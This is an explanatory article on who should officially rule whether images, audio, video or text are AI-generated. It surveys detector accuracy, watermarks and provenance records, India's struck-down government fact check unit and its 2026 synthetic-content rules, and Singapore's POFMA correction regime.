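# Who should officially decide whether content is AI-generated

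## What an official finding that content is AI-generated involves

An official finding that content is AI-generated is a decision, by a person or body with authority over the matter, that artificial intelligence (AI) produced or substantially altered an image, sound recording, video or text. Ministers, courts, election commissions, police laboratories and social media companies make such findings, and independent groups publish their own, usually without legal force. An adjudicator is anyone who makes a finding with official or binding effect, and synthetic content is material that AI produced or altered. The most notorious form of synthetic content is the deepfake, which is audio or video that realistically shows a real person saying or doing something they did not.

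Adjudicators do harm if they pass a fabricated video as genuine, which helps it spread, or declare an authentic recording synthetic (a false positive), which takes evidence away from the public.

The French riots of October 2026 produced both kinds of worry within a few days. Lee and Summers, who checked posts for the fact-checking unit of the Australian news agency AAP, found in *Fake footage of French riots spreads online* that some of the footage was AI-generated and some was old imagery unrelated to the riots. On 21 October President Emmanuel Macron, speaking in Doha, denounced AI images of scenes that had never taken place (Boero 2026, *Des scènes qui ne se sont jamais passées*). The commentary newsletter Popular AI (2026) objected in *Macron’s AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* that Macron had not identified the images he disputed. Real violence had also taken place, and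 a viewer who had seen several clips could not tell from Macron's remark which to discount.

### Synthesis and falsity

A finding of synthesis determines whether AI made or altered an item. It is separate from a finding of falsity, which determines whether what the item says or implies is untrue, however someone made it. The two require different evidence, because synthesis depends on the file and its history, while falsity depends on what happened in the world.

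Regulators tend to treat whether AI was used and whether the content misleads as a single question. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, defines deepfakes in *Deepfake Defences* (2024) as audio-visual content generated or manipulated using AI that misrepresents someone or something. According to *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026), the European Commission's election guidelines for very large platforms recommend labels for synthetic or manipulated images, audio and video that "falsely appear authentic or truthful". Researchers who study labels separate the two questions. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of labelling under EU law, points to work on the trade-off between process-based labels, which describe how an item was made, and harm-based labels, which warn that it may mislead.

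Four items show why the separation matters.

It is correct to find that a clearly labelled parody video made entirely by AI is synthetic, but wrong to find that it is false, because nobody is asserting anything. If someone reposts the video without the label or other context, the joke becomes a false claim even though the video hasn't changed. Ofcom lists the 2023 picture of Pope Francis in a designer puffer jacket among its examples of harmless synthetic content, yet CJR's *Do AI Detection Tools Work?* (2025) describes the same picture as startlingly convincing.

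A real news photograph retouched with AI to improve the light shows nothing false, but whether it counts as synthetic depends on how much alteration is "substantial", and there is no agreed threshold. For *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) of NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, had AI tools brighten 15 authentic war photographs and blur the backgrounds. Five commercial detection services flagged between 27% and 93% of the edited pictures. Phone cameras make the distinction harder, because they merge exposures and remove noise with learned models. In *LAION-Mobile*, Von Stryk and Keuper (2026) count a picture as real if a camera captured a physical scene, and as fake only if a generative model synthesised its content. Under that rule the brightened photographs would be real, but another of NewsGuard's edits,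 which swapped the flags in a picture to move the scene to Israel, would be fake even though most of the image was unchanged.

A real video with a false caption is the opposite case, since AI had no part in it but the claim is untrue. One example is the old footage that circulated as French rioting. A similar case is the well-known clip of the American politician Nancy Pelosi, which someone slowed down to make her seem to slur her words. Ofcom calls such items "cheapfakes" and excludes them from its paper. Even a flawless AI detector would clear them all, so an adjudicator with power only over AI-generated content can do nothing about them. Viewers may also take a finding that they are not AI-generated as an endorsement.

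The last item is a cloned voice reading a speech that the person really did give. The sound is wholly synthetic, but the words are accurate. If the poster presents it as a reading, it misleads nobody; Ofcom mentions synthetic audio that replaces the voices of people with ALS. If the poster presents it as a recording of the occasion, it misleads listeners about the tone, the pauses and whether they are hearing a recording, even though a transcript would be accurate. The New York Times reported the reverse case in *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026). A reporter read out a text that AI had written, so only the words were AI-generated, and every audio detector correctly identified the voice as real.

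### Detectors

A detector is software that estimates how likely an item is to be synthetic. Its developers train it on large numbers of real and synthetic examples to score new items, and someone then chooses the threshold above which an item is flagged. A higher threshold means fewer false positives but more missed fakes. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen authentic item. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

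Published detectors routinely score above 0.99 on the collections their developers used, but they do far worse on material from the internet. On *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), a test collection of deepfakes that circulated on social media in 2024, the best freely available detector had an AUC of 0.58. Average AUC fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drop in accuracy, from 99% on a standard laboratory set to 68.2% on real-world deepfakes. It attributes the drop partly to old training material and partly to edits users make to videos before posting them, such as captions, stickers and skin-smoothing filters.

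Commercial products do better, though unevenly. On the images in the 2024 collection the best of them was right 82% of the time, according to *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025), and *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that none reached 90% on the collection. Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026), in *VendorBench-100*, gave five commercial services 100 images that they had picked for difficulty, 79 fake and 21 real:

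| Service | Fakes caught | Real photos wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 99% | 3 of 21 |
| Reality Defender | 84% | 2 of 21 |
| TruthScan | 35% | 0 of 21 |
| Hive | 30% | 0 of 21 |
| Sightengine | 25% | 0 of 21 |

The sample is too small to rank products, but it shows the trade-off clearly. It also shows that an accuracy figure alone means little, because a program that called every image fake would have scored 79% on this set. The hardest fakes to detect were real photographs with a small AI edit, because almost everything the detector examines in them is authentic. The New York Times reached the same conclusion after more than 1,000 scans. Most of the tools it tried judged as real an altered picture of an arrested woman that the White House had posted.

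Detectors sometimes flag real pictures as AI-generated. The New York Times found them better at recognising authentic images than fake ones, but NewsGuard's test suggests otherwise. In that test, 10 of 75 verdicts (13.33%) on untouched war photographs were wrong, including 6 of 15 from the worst service. The choice of pictures probably explains much of the gap. The head of one of the services told NewsGuard that compression, blur, high contrast and odd lighting can all trigger false flags, and photographs from war zones often have these features.

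In a larger study, Von Stryk and Keuper attribute much of the problem to the threshold. They ran twelve research detectors on 9,115 real smartphone photographs. With its threshold fitted to images from older AI generators, one detector, UnivFD, wrongly flagged 0.2% of the photographs. With the threshold refitted to modern AI images, it flagged 39.1% of them, and the rates for all twelve detectors ranged from 17% to 91%. When false positives were held to 1% on the modern test set, no detector caught more than 3.8% of the fakes. Nearly all the phones in the sample predate 2021, so the study barely covers current cameras, and it included no commercial detectors.

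*Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* (2026) describes a detector in use on a large platform that reached 86.0% accuracy on a set of highly realistic AI images. In *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a Microsoft team, Young, Vaughan and colleagues, guesses at about 95% for a proprietary detector when it knows the generator and nobody is trying to fool it. An adjudicator in a contested case can't count on either condition. Unaided judgement can't fill the gap, since a meta-analysis cited in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) found that people spot deepfakes no better than chance. Some tests are also inconclusive, as one by a police laboratory in Taiwan was.

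### Why most flags can be wrong

When fakes are rare, most of the posts flagged by even a good detector can be genuine. In an invented example, a platform scans 1,000,000 posts, of which 1% are synthetic. Its detector catches 95% of the synthetic posts and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It therefore flags 9,500 synthetic posts and 19,800 genuine ones, so about 68% of its flags are wrong.

- Of the 10,000 synthetic posts, it flags 9,500 and misses 500.
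- Of the 990,000 authentic posts, it flags 19,800.
- It raises 29,300 flags in all, and 9,500 / 29,300 ≈ 32% of them are right.

If *p* is the share of items that are synthetic, *s* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the false positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). Using NewsGuard's figure of 13.33% for *f* instead of 2% lowers that share in the example from 32% to about 7%.

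The value of *p* depends on who can bring a case. Suppose the same imaginary detector examines only items that somebody has already challenged with reasons, and half of them are synthetic. About 98% of its flags would then be correct. A detector that is too unreliable to judge everything on a platform automatically can therefore be useful to a court or commission that hears a few dozen disputes, provided that complainants do not challenge large numbers of authentic recordings they dislike.

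### Watermarks and provenance records

Imperceptible watermarks provide evidence that does not depend on guessing from appearances. The generator hides a pattern in the image or sound as it produces it, and matching software can read the pattern later. In October 2026, a picture spread that showed an older couple whom French rioters had supposedly robbed and stripped. The file contained SynthID, Google's watermark, so Summers could confirm in *Photo of couple stripped bare in Paris riots is an AI-generated fake* that the picture was AI-generated.

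A genuine watermark is strong evidence that content is AI-generated, but the lack of one is very little evidence that content is authentic. The European Broadcasting Union's survey of company tools (EBU, 2026) found that tools from Google, OpenAI, Meta and TikTok recognise only content from the company's own systems or from partners that use the same mark. Heavy compression or photographing a screen can defeat SynthID, and Meta's tool missed some of the company's own images after cropping. Anyone who wants to deceive can also use an open-source generator that adds no watermark. Conversely, an attacker can add a watermark to an authentic photograph so that it tests as synthetic.

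A provenance record is signed data attached to a file that describes how someone made and edited it. The main standard is C2PA, from an industry coalition that Microsoft helped to found. A camera or an AI tool writes the history into the file and adds a cryptographic signature. Any later tampering breaks the signature, so a valid record shows who signed the file and that it has not changed since. In Young and colleagues' words, it "is not proof that the content is true", because trust in the content depends on trust in the signer. Someone who controls every program on an ordinary computer may be able to sign a false history. Removing the record altogether is even easier.

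Platforms often do not read the record of a file's AI origin. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, put 516 AI-made posts on five platforms in 2025, and the platforms labelled 169. Its March 2026 follow-up, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, found that LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the test items, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third and Instagram 15 of 105. This is partly because Meta's generator records AI origin in a metadata field that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube do not check, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*.

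New laws are pushing companies to supply this evidence. Since 2 August 2026, the California AI Transparency Act has required large providers of generative AI to put hidden disclosures in their output and to offer a public tool that detects it. Transparency duties under the EU's AI Act began on the same day. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) notes that only state authorities can enforce the Californian rules. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* checked thirteen companies soon after the deadline. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector, and only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every image from its own generator. Even if every company complied, these duties would not settle who rules on a disputed item.

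### Originals and witnesses

The oldest methods, such as comparing footage with other sources, remain the most persuasive in hard cases. In spring 2026 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video of himself in a café to rebut rumours of his death. Users circulated a result from the detector Hive that gave a 96.9% probability of AI generation. Blachez and colleagues report that comparison with other pictures and videos from the same café confirmed the video was authentic, and that a light edit blurring the background had apparently triggered the detector. Reverse image search can identify recycled footage by finding where it was published earlier. The Associated Press's verification editor told Digiday, in *The rise of deepfakes poses a new trust challenge for publishers* (2026), that her team still relies on reverse image search and on consulting experts, because old signs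 of AI generation such as extra fingers have disappeared.

These methods are slow and require another record for comparison. A private phone call or whispered remark may have none, and the person who holds the original may have reasons to withhold it. The reliability of testimony depends on the witness. A local fire department ended a rumour about an explosion at the Pentagon by publicly denying it, though by then nearly four thousand posts on X had spread or mentioned the fake photograph and the stock market had dipped. The firefighters knew whether the building was on fire and had no stake in the answer. A politician who denies the words on a leaked tape also knows the truth, but has a strong reason to lie.

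### What follows from a finding

The mildest effect of a finding is a private warning to the person who posted the item or is about to share it. A label, visible to every viewer, marks the item as made or altered by AI. A correction notice is an official statement that must appear beside a disputed item, which stays online. A takedown removes or blocks the item. The person who posted or shared it can also be punished with a fine, account suspension or prosecution.

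The heavier effects require more than a finding that content is AI-generated. A "made with AI" label is accurate on both the parody and the cloned voice, but a correction notice that contradicts either of them requires a finding that it is false, and a criminal penalty usually requires proof of intent as well. Labels also have drawbacks. *Drowning in AI Slop* cites studies in which they reduced belief in true claims made with AI and raised belief in misleading AI content that carried no label. The second effect matters because platforms miss a third or more of known synthetic posts. Platforms have also put AI labels on photographers' real pictures.

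A finding can affect a poster without being announced. The platform team behind the 86.0% detector ran it on every post with more than 500 views and identified accounts that posted AI material excessively. It excluded those with high engagement and demoted the rest for new and occasional users.

### Who decides, and who might steer them

Adjudicators fall into three groups. State adjudicators, such as ministers, police laboratories, election commissions and courts, can compel others to act. Platforms decide under their own rules, handle an enormous volume of content, and often hold the uploaded file and its metadata. Independent adjudicators, such as certified dispute bodies, fact-checkers and forensic experts, are separate from both, and most can only persuade others to act.

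Each kind of adjudicator can be captured, meaning that those with an interest in its findings control or steer it. A government can appoint the officials who rule on recordings of its own ministers. Platforms have a commercial interest in the findings because labelled AI posts can attract less engagement, and the demotion scheme above spared the accounts that attracted the most. Independent bodies need funders and clients, and a forensic firm that sells detection benefits from alarm about fakes. Capture can happen without a bribe or an instruction, since choosing which cases to hear or where to set a detector's threshold may be enough.

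The liar's dividend is the benefit a person gains by dismissing an authentic recording as fake. It grows as the public learns about deepfakes, because the excuse becomes easier to believe. Detectors can also add to it. Young and colleagues describe an attack in which someone uses a generator to make a near copy of a real image, then discredits the original by having a detector correctly identify the copy as synthetic. They also point out that, paradoxically, people trust detectors more as detectors improve, so the remaining errors do more damage. An official adjudicator's errors are more harmful still. If a captured adjudicator certifies a genuine recording as synthetic, the person the recording incriminates no longer has to persuade anyone, and critics who keep sharing it may face a label, a takedown or a prosecution.

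## India: a government fact check unit struck down in court

In April 2023 the Indian government adopted a rule that let it decide which online statements about its work were false. Kunal Kamra, a stand-up comedian, challenged the rule in court four days later, and the Bombay High Court struck it down in September 2024. The government has appealed. Officials still order platforms to remove posts through a separate procedure that requires no public finding. Since February 2026, platforms have also had to identify and label synthetic content themselves.

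### How the 2023 rule worked

India's safe harbour is Section 79 of the Information Technology Act, 2000. It shields "intermediaries" (platforms and other services that carry other people's material) from liability for what users post, as long as they meet certain conditions. The government sets many of those conditions in its IT Rules of 2021. On 6 April 2023 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology added another, Rule 3(1)(b)(v).

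The ministry would name a fact check unit in the official gazette, and the unit would identify information about "any business of the Central Government" that it judged "fake or false or misleading". Platforms had to make reasonable efforts not to host such information and to stop users from sharing it. Under Rule 7, a platform that failed to do so lost the protection of Section 79 and became liable to punishment under any law in force. The Supreme Court of India's order in *Editors Guild of India v. Union of India* (2024) quotes both provisions.

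Suppose a user posted that a ministry had cancelled a pension scheme, and the unit declared the post misleading. The platform could remove the post, or keep it and face any later lawsuit without its usual defence. The user had no part in the procedure and, according to *Challenge to the IT Rules 2023* on the court-tracking site Supreme Court Observer, no way to appeal. It made no difference whether the post was a typed sentence, a real video or a deepfake, because the unit would judge whether it was false, not whether it was AI-generated.

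### A split court and a tie-breaking judge

Kamra argued that officials would single out his political satire. The Editors Guild of India and the Association of Indian Magazines filed their own petitions in June 2023. The rule could not operate until the ministry named a unit, and the government promised the court that it would not name one yet. It extended that promise eleven times before agreeing in September to wait for the judgment.

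On 31 January 2024 the two judges hearing the case disagreed on every aspect of it. Justice Gautam Patel would have struck the rule down. He objected that the unit would become the "sole authority" on whether a statement was true, and that an official could call anything fake. He wrote that "misleading" is "entirely subjective". When the government argued that it was best placed to know the truth about its own affairs, Patel answered that every citizen could say the same. He also found that the government had not shown how the unit would do its work.

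Patel called platforms a "vulnerable segment". He expected them to comply whether or not the unit was right, because a platform gains little by defending one user's post and risks losing its safe harbour if it does. The government would then control "the right to place an opposing point of view".

Justice Neela Gokhale upheld the rule. She called the challenge premature because it rested on abuse that had not happened, and thought it unfair to presume bias merely because the government appointed the unit. Anyone aggrieved could go to court, so a court would make the final decision, not the unit. Verdictum's *Supreme Court Refuses To Stay Bombay High Court Order* also quotes her argument that the right to take part in a democracy means little without access to authentic information.

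But the rule she upheld was narrower than the one the ministry had written. She read four safeguards into it:

- A platform need only place a disclaimer on the item, much as Singapore's ministers order correction notices.
- The rule applies only where there is actual malice, meaning knowledge that the item is false or reckless disregard of the truth.
- It reaches only speech that the state may restrict under Article 19(2) of the constitution.
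- If a platform does block an item, the procedure in the Blocking Rules of 2009 applies.

Those limits would have made the unit much milder, but none of them appears in the rule. They came from what the Solicitor General, Tushar Mehta, had told the court, and the petitioners' lawyers said that Gokhale had rewritten the rule.

The case went to a third judge, A.S. Chandurkar. On 11 March 2024 he declined to suspend the rule while he considered the case, because he thought nothing irreversible would follow. On 20 March, with a general election approaching, the government named the fact check unit of its press office, the Press Information Bureau, as the official one. The Supreme Court stayed that notification the next day. Its judges said that the challenge touched "core values" of free speech and raised serious constitutional questions, but gave no opinion on who was right.

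The bureau's unit therefore held its legal power for one day. No cases arose under the rule, so neither Patel's fear of abuse nor Gokhale's confidence in the courts was tested.

Chandurkar sided with Patel on 20 September 2024. Six days later the High Court issued its final order, *Kunal Kamra v Union of India* (2024), which declared the amendment unconstitutional in line with the majority's view. Patel had left the court by then. Gokhale, who had found the amendment valid, was one of the two judges who signed the order.

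### The grounds and the government's replies

The complaint about vagueness had a precedent in *Shreya Singhal v Union of India* (2015), in which the Supreme Court struck down Section 66A of the same Act because its terms were too vague. Kamra made the same objection to "business of the Central Government", and the petitioners pointed out that nobody had defined "misleading". Mehta replied that "business" took its meaning from the rules that govern how ministries conduct their work. The government also promised not to apply the rule to satire, comedy or political opinion. Gautam Bhatia, who appeared for the challengers in the Supreme Court, argued that a promise to apply an unconstitutional provision fairly cannot make it constitutional. Chandurkar agreed. He held that "fake or false or misleading" was vague and overbroad, and that no concession by the government could make it valid.

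The equality argument, under Article 14, was that the rule gave the central government special treatment. Darius Khambata, another lawyer for the challengers, saw no reason for a unit that dealt only with that government's business. Patel found it odd that platforms could take down child abuse material or pirated work only after a grievance procedure, while an official finding was enough for a claim about a ministry. He also objected that the rule treated online publication differently from print, which he considered a breach of the right to practise a profession under Article 19(1)(g). The government defended the rule as a public-interest measure against false news and said that fact-checkers would work from evidence. That defence explains why a state might want fact-checkers, but not why they should check only claims about the central government.

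The main free speech dispute was over Article 19(2), which lists the grounds on which the state may restrict expression, such as public order and defamation. The Supreme Court has held that the list is exhaustive, and falsity is not on it. Gokhale dealt with this by holding that a platform would lose its safe harbour only if the item also fell under one of the listed grounds. Chandurkar refused to narrow the rule in that way. He added that the words "knowingly and intentionally", which limit other parts of the clause, did not apply to the part about government business. On his reading, honestly believing a post was true would have been no defence.

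No platform had challenged the rule. Mehta argued that this showed platforms did not feel threatened. Khambata argued that it showed the opposite, because a platform guided by commercial interest would simply delete whatever the unit flagged. Khambata's reading fits platforms' incentives better, and Chandurkar also found a chilling effect on platforms.

The next ground was that the ministry had exceeded its powers under the parent Act. Chandurkar found that the government had not shown that it laid the amendment before both houses of Parliament, as Section 87(3) of the Act requires. Two clauses supposedly authorised the rule. One concerns guidelines for intermediaries. Chandurkar rejected the other because it concerns the procedure for blocking orders under Section 69A, a separate power to make platforms block content. Gokhale had found the rule within the ministry's powers. Mehta told the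 Supreme Court that Section 69A could not cope with the spread of false news. That is a reason for Parliament to grant a new power, but it does not show that Parliament had done so.

The last ground is central to the question of official adjudication. Kamra said that the government would be "the Judge and the Prosecutor" in disputes about itself, and another of the challengers' lawyers warned of "a singularity of truth" during an election. The government replied that courts would remain the final arbiters, because a platform sued over a post could still defend it as true. This is legally correct, but a court would decide only if the platform kept the post up and someone sued. If the platform deleted the post, only the user would have a reason to go to court, and would have to pay for a lawyer to get it restored.

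### The appeal to the Supreme Court

The government appealed in December 2024, but the Supreme Court did not take up the case until 10 March 2026. The court gave the government's opponents four weeks to respond and scheduled the case before three judges on 4 May (*Union of India v. Kunal Kamra*, 2026).

Mehta asked the court to suspend the High Court's judgment during the appeal, and Chief Justice Surya Kant refused. The Association of Indian Magazines says the refusal prevents the government from operating the unit in the meantime, according to Moneylife's *Fact Check Unit Row* (2026).

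The refusal did not show that the court favoured the challengers. *'Important Issue' : Supreme Court Agrees To Hear Union's Challenge* (Bawa, 2026) reports that Kant called the question one of "paramount importance", complained about how some platforms behave and said that even the army and police were not spared from fake news. Supreme Court Observer's *SC issues notice in Union’s appeal on IT Rules 2023* reports that Kant also said any system of regulation would need clearly defined safeguards, and that Mehta told the judges there was "no intent to suppress humour, satire or critique".

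Arvind Datar, for the media groups, said that changes to the IT Rules in 2025 had made the fact check unit redundant. The appeal was still pending in July 2026, when the government asked the court to combine it with four cases about those other powers.

### Takedown notices and the Sahyog portal

The powers Datar had in mind come from Section 79(3)(b) of the Act, under which a platform can lose its safe harbour if it keeps unlawful material online after official notice. Under Rule 3(1)(d), which the government amended in 2025, that notice may be a court order or an order from a government agency. To speed up the agency orders, the home ministry's Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre created Sahyog, an online portal through which officials send notices straight to the platforms.

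An official who sends a notice of this kind alleges that a post is unlawful but, unlike a fact checker, does not have to determine whether it is true or whether AI made it. The public therefore sees no finding to compare with the evidence.

X, formerly Twitter, resisted joining the portal and sued in the Karnataka High Court. Justice M. Nagaprasanna dismissed the case on 24 September 2025. *HC junks X plea against portal* (Arvind, 2025) reports that he called the portal an "instrument of public good" and held that free speech was no reason to leave social media unregulated. X said it would appeal, and that the portal "allows millions of police officers to issue arbitrary takedown orders" without a judge (Sharma, 2025). Kamra and a senior advocate, Haresh Jagtiani, brought their own challenges to the portal in Bombay in February 2026.

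The government then asked the Supreme Court to take over all of these cases, along with its fact check appeal. The Tech Trace's *SC stays challenges to Section 79(3)(b) content takedown regime* explains that the government wanted one authoritative reading of *Shreya Singhal*, because the Karnataka court had relied on that judgment to uphold one rule and the Bombay court had relied on it to strike down another. The newsletter points out that the first rule governs how platforms must remove unlawful content, while the second defined what users must not post. The two High Court rulings can therefore both stand, and the conflict may be smaller than the government suggests.

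On 22 July 2026 the Supreme Court suspended the four cases in *Union of India v. Digipub News India Foundation* (2026) but left the Sahyog portal running. In March 2024, by contrast, it had stopped the fact check unit from operating while judges considered the rule. On 11 September the Bombay High Court put off Kamra's case against the portal indefinitely, according to Free Press Journal's *Bombay HC Adjourns Kunal Kamra’s Plea Against Sahyog Portal Sine Die*.

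Courts have continued to favour the portal in other proceedings. The Gujarat High Court directed X to join it, and in August X asked the court to modify that order (LiveLaw, *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction*, 2026). In October the Supreme Court, discussing child abuse material, said that its expectations of the portal were "much more than what it is, as of now, capable of doing" (Hindustan Times, *Sahyog Portal could detect, remove child abuse material*, 2026).

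The closest available evidence of how a government might use a fact check unit is how officials have used these notices. The Wire's *Supreme Court Stays HC Proceedings Challenging Legality of Sahyog Portal* (2026) cites official data showing that agencies sent over 2,300 blocking orders to 19 platforms in the year to October 2025. Court records give more detail on the notices sent to X. The Hindu's *Almost 30% of MHA’s takedown notices to X target posts* found that nearly a third of the 66 notices the home ministry's centre sent X over about a year concerned ministers or central agencies. The subjects included the prime minister, the home minister and the home minister's son.

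A longer set of 91 notices, covering March 2024 to November 2025, targets more than 1,100 links. Ghosh (2025) counted 566 links that officials had flagged for disturbing public order and 124 for targeting political and public figures.

These figures show that officials often act on posts about their own superiors, but not how many of the notices were wrong. A post about the finance minister may be legitimate criticism or a fraudulent advertisement that uses a deepfake of her to sell shares, and a count by subject includes both. Individual cases are more concerning. In *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’*, Singh (2026) describes how posts by journalists, opposition parties and activists were removed with little explanation and few ways to contest the decision.

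The threat behind the notices may be weaker than Patel supposed. A parliamentary panel found that no platform had ever lost its safe harbour, even after complying late, according to a headline on ThePrint's *Sahyog portal* page (2026). But the government still used the threat in April 2026, when it told the Delhi High Court that X risked losing its immunity by leaving up posts by the journalist Rana Ayyub, as Hindusthan Samachar reported in *Government Warns of Stripping X's Safe Harbour Protections Over Unaddressed Inflammatory Posts* (2026). X could afford to test the point in court, but smaller platforms may prefer to delete posts.

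### The 2026 rules on synthetic content

None of the powers described so far depends on whether AI made the item. On 10 February 2026, after a public consultation on a draft in October 2025, the government added rules that do depend on this (DSCI's *IT (Amendment) Rules, 2026*, 2026). They took effect ten days later. The rules also include synthetic material in the "information" that platforms must act on when it is unlawful (Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI generated content*, 2026), so officials can use the takedown procedure against it too.

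The rules cover "synthetically generated information". The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026), summarises this as audio, images or video created or altered artificially or algorithmically with a computer, so that it looks authentic and its people or events seem indistinguishable from real ones. The definition excludes good-faith editing such as colour adjustment, noise reduction and compression. It also excludes translation and accessibility changes that leave the substance unchanged, and ordinary documents and teaching materials that do not create a false record.

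This definition resolves some of the hard cases from the previous section. The war photographs that NewsGuard brightened would probably count as routine edits, while the picture with swapped flags would be synthetic. The definition would cover a cloned voice even if it read out the speaker's exact words, but not a real video with a false caption, because nobody altered the video. It does not require the use of AI, so it arguably covers the slowed-down clip of Nancy Pelosi.

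Companies that offer tools for making such content must label it prominently and embed permanent metadata, including an identifier that links the item to their system. They must also use automated tools to stop users from making or sharing unlawful kinds, such as sexual images of people who did not consent, false documents and deceptive portrayals of people or events. Deceptive portrayals are much harder to block automatically than the others, because identifying them requires determining whether the content is false as well as whether it is AI-generated.

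Platforms with more than 5 million registered users in India must also ask users to declare whether an upload is synthetic, check the declaration by technical means and label the item if it is. The person posting therefore decides first, but the platform effectively makes the decision with its detector or metadata reader. No minister, police laboratory or court has to find that an item is synthetic before it is labelled.

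A large platform that knowingly lets violating synthetic content through fails its due diligence duty, on which its safe harbour depends. Hogan Lovells lists no equivalent sanction for labelling a genuine video as synthetic. A cautious company would therefore set a low threshold for its detectors and accept more false positives. A user who objects must first complain to the platform, under grievance deadlines that the same amendments shortened.

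The rules may also face one of the objections that defeated the fact check unit. Chambers' *Government Notifies Information Technology Amendment Rules 2026* (2026) lists the provisions the ministry relied on, including the two clauses disputed in Kamra's case. The new rules fit one of these clauses better than the fact check unit did, because a duty to label is recognisably a guideline for intermediaries. A challenger could still question whether that clause covers compulsory screening of what users create.

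### Three hours to act

The same amendments cut the time for acting on a government or court order from 36 hours to three. The change applies to all content, not only AI material, according to *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* (2026).

Three hours is seldom enough time to find out whether a removal order is justified. The poster is also unlikely to get a lawyer before a judge in that time, so any review will usually come after the post is deleted.

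A platform may not even have time to check that an order is real. In autumn 2026 X told two Indian digital rights groups, the Internet Freedom Foundation and the Software Freedom Law Centre, that the Delhi Police had asked it to act against their accounts and posts. The groups went to the Delhi High Court. On 6 November X told the judge that an impostor had sent the notices and that X had complained to the real police, according to webindia123's *Delhi HC disposes of IFF, SFLC pleas* (2026). The judge closed the case after X promised not to act against either account.

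## Singapore: ministers order corrections and courts review them afterwards

Since October 2019, the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (POFMA) has let Singapore's ministers officially declare online statements false, including statements about their own work. An Indian court refused this kind of power to the fact check unit. Ministers mostly use POFMA to order correction notices, which leave the disputed post online, and the person who posted it can later ask a judge to overrule the minister. POFMA applies to false statements whether or not anyone used AI. A separate 2024 law bans realistic digital fakes of election candidates.

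### From a minister's finding to a judge

Any minister may issue a direction if someone has communicated a false statement of fact in Singapore over the internet and the minister believes that a direction is in the public interest. The Act defines that interest broadly, including security, public health and safety, foreign relations, elections, preventing hostility between groups, and preventing "a diminution of public confidence" in the government. A minister can therefore act against a false statement because it damages trust in the minister's own department.

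The minister then instructs the POFMA Office to issue a direction. The POFMA Office's *POFMA Action Taken Up To 1 Jul 2026* (2026) gives the number of each kind:

| Order | Who receives it | What they must do | Issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction direction | Whoever communicated the statement | Put up a correction notice | 146 |
| Targeted correction direction | A platform | Show the notice to users who saw the statement | 39 |
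| General correction direction | Platforms, newspapers, broadcasters or telecoms firms | Show the notice to all their users in Singapore | 5 |
| Stop communication direction | Whoever communicated the statement | Stop communicating it | 0 |
| Disabling direction | A platform | Block the statement in Singapore | 0 |
| Access blocking order | Internet providers | Block the site or page | 5 |
| Access disabling order | A platform | Block a page already declared a repeat source | 3 |

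Ministers have never ordered anyone to take down an individual statement, but they have had whole sites and pages blocked, typically after someone ignored a milder order. When the activist Kokila Annamalai did not comply with a correction direction in October 2024, the home affairs minister ordered Meta and X to alert users who had seen her posts, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Minister for Home Affairs Instructs POFMA Office to Issue Targeted Correction Direction* (2024). A page that carries three officially identified falsehoods within six months can become a "declared online location". Its owner must then warn visitors and may not earn money from it.

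A recipient has to comply even if he or she had no reason to think the statement false. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *The Online Citizen Pte Ltd v Attorney-General* (2021) sets out how to contest a direction:

1. The recipient applies to the same minister to cancel or change it. The minister has two working days to answer.
2. If the minister refuses, the recipient has 14 days to appeal to the High Court.
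3. The court should hold a hearing within six days of the filing, and the minister must reply within three days of receiving the papers.

K. Shanmugam, then law minister, told Parliament that a recipient of an order could be in court nine days after first objecting. The High Court moved quickly in the first case, which the opposition Singapore Democratic Party (SDP) brought in January 2020. The party applied to the minister on 3 January, had a hearing on 16 January and lost on 5 February.

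The notice stays up during the appeal unless the recipient can show that complying is technically impossible. A judge may set a direction aside on only three grounds: the recipient did not communicate the statement in Singapore, the statement is true or is not a statement of fact, or compliance is technically impossible. The judge cannot set it aside because the public interest in it is weak. Someone who thinks the minister acted for political reasons would have to seek ordinary judicial review, in which judges examine whether a decision was lawful but do not reconsider its merits.

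During elections, senior civil servants stand in for the ministers, who may be candidates. They issued 20 correction directions in the 2020 campaign, according to *Five years of Pofma* (Goh, 2024), a review for the Straits Times. These civil servants may not be very independent of the ministers. One of them issued a direction in that campaign "on the instruction of" a minister, according to the Singapore High Court's judgment in *Singapore Democratic Party v Attorney-General* (2022).

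### The 2021 judgment

The Court of Appeal's first POFMA judgment, in October 2021, decided two appeals together. The SDP had received three correction directions over an article and two Facebook posts about Singaporeans losing professional jobs to foreigners. The Online Citizen, an independent news site, had received one for an article repeating a claim by a Malaysian group, Lawyers for Liberty, that officers at Changi Prison kicked a prisoner's neck to break it if the rope snapped during a hanging.

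Both argued that POFMA violated the constitutional right to free speech. The government replied that the right does not protect a falsehood, even before a court has found it false. The judges called that untenable, because the minister "may, after all, be mistaken", and held that a statement is protected until a court finds it false. But they held that a correction notice does not restrict speech, because the author can leave the post unchanged and add an equally visible statement that they are challenging the minister's order.

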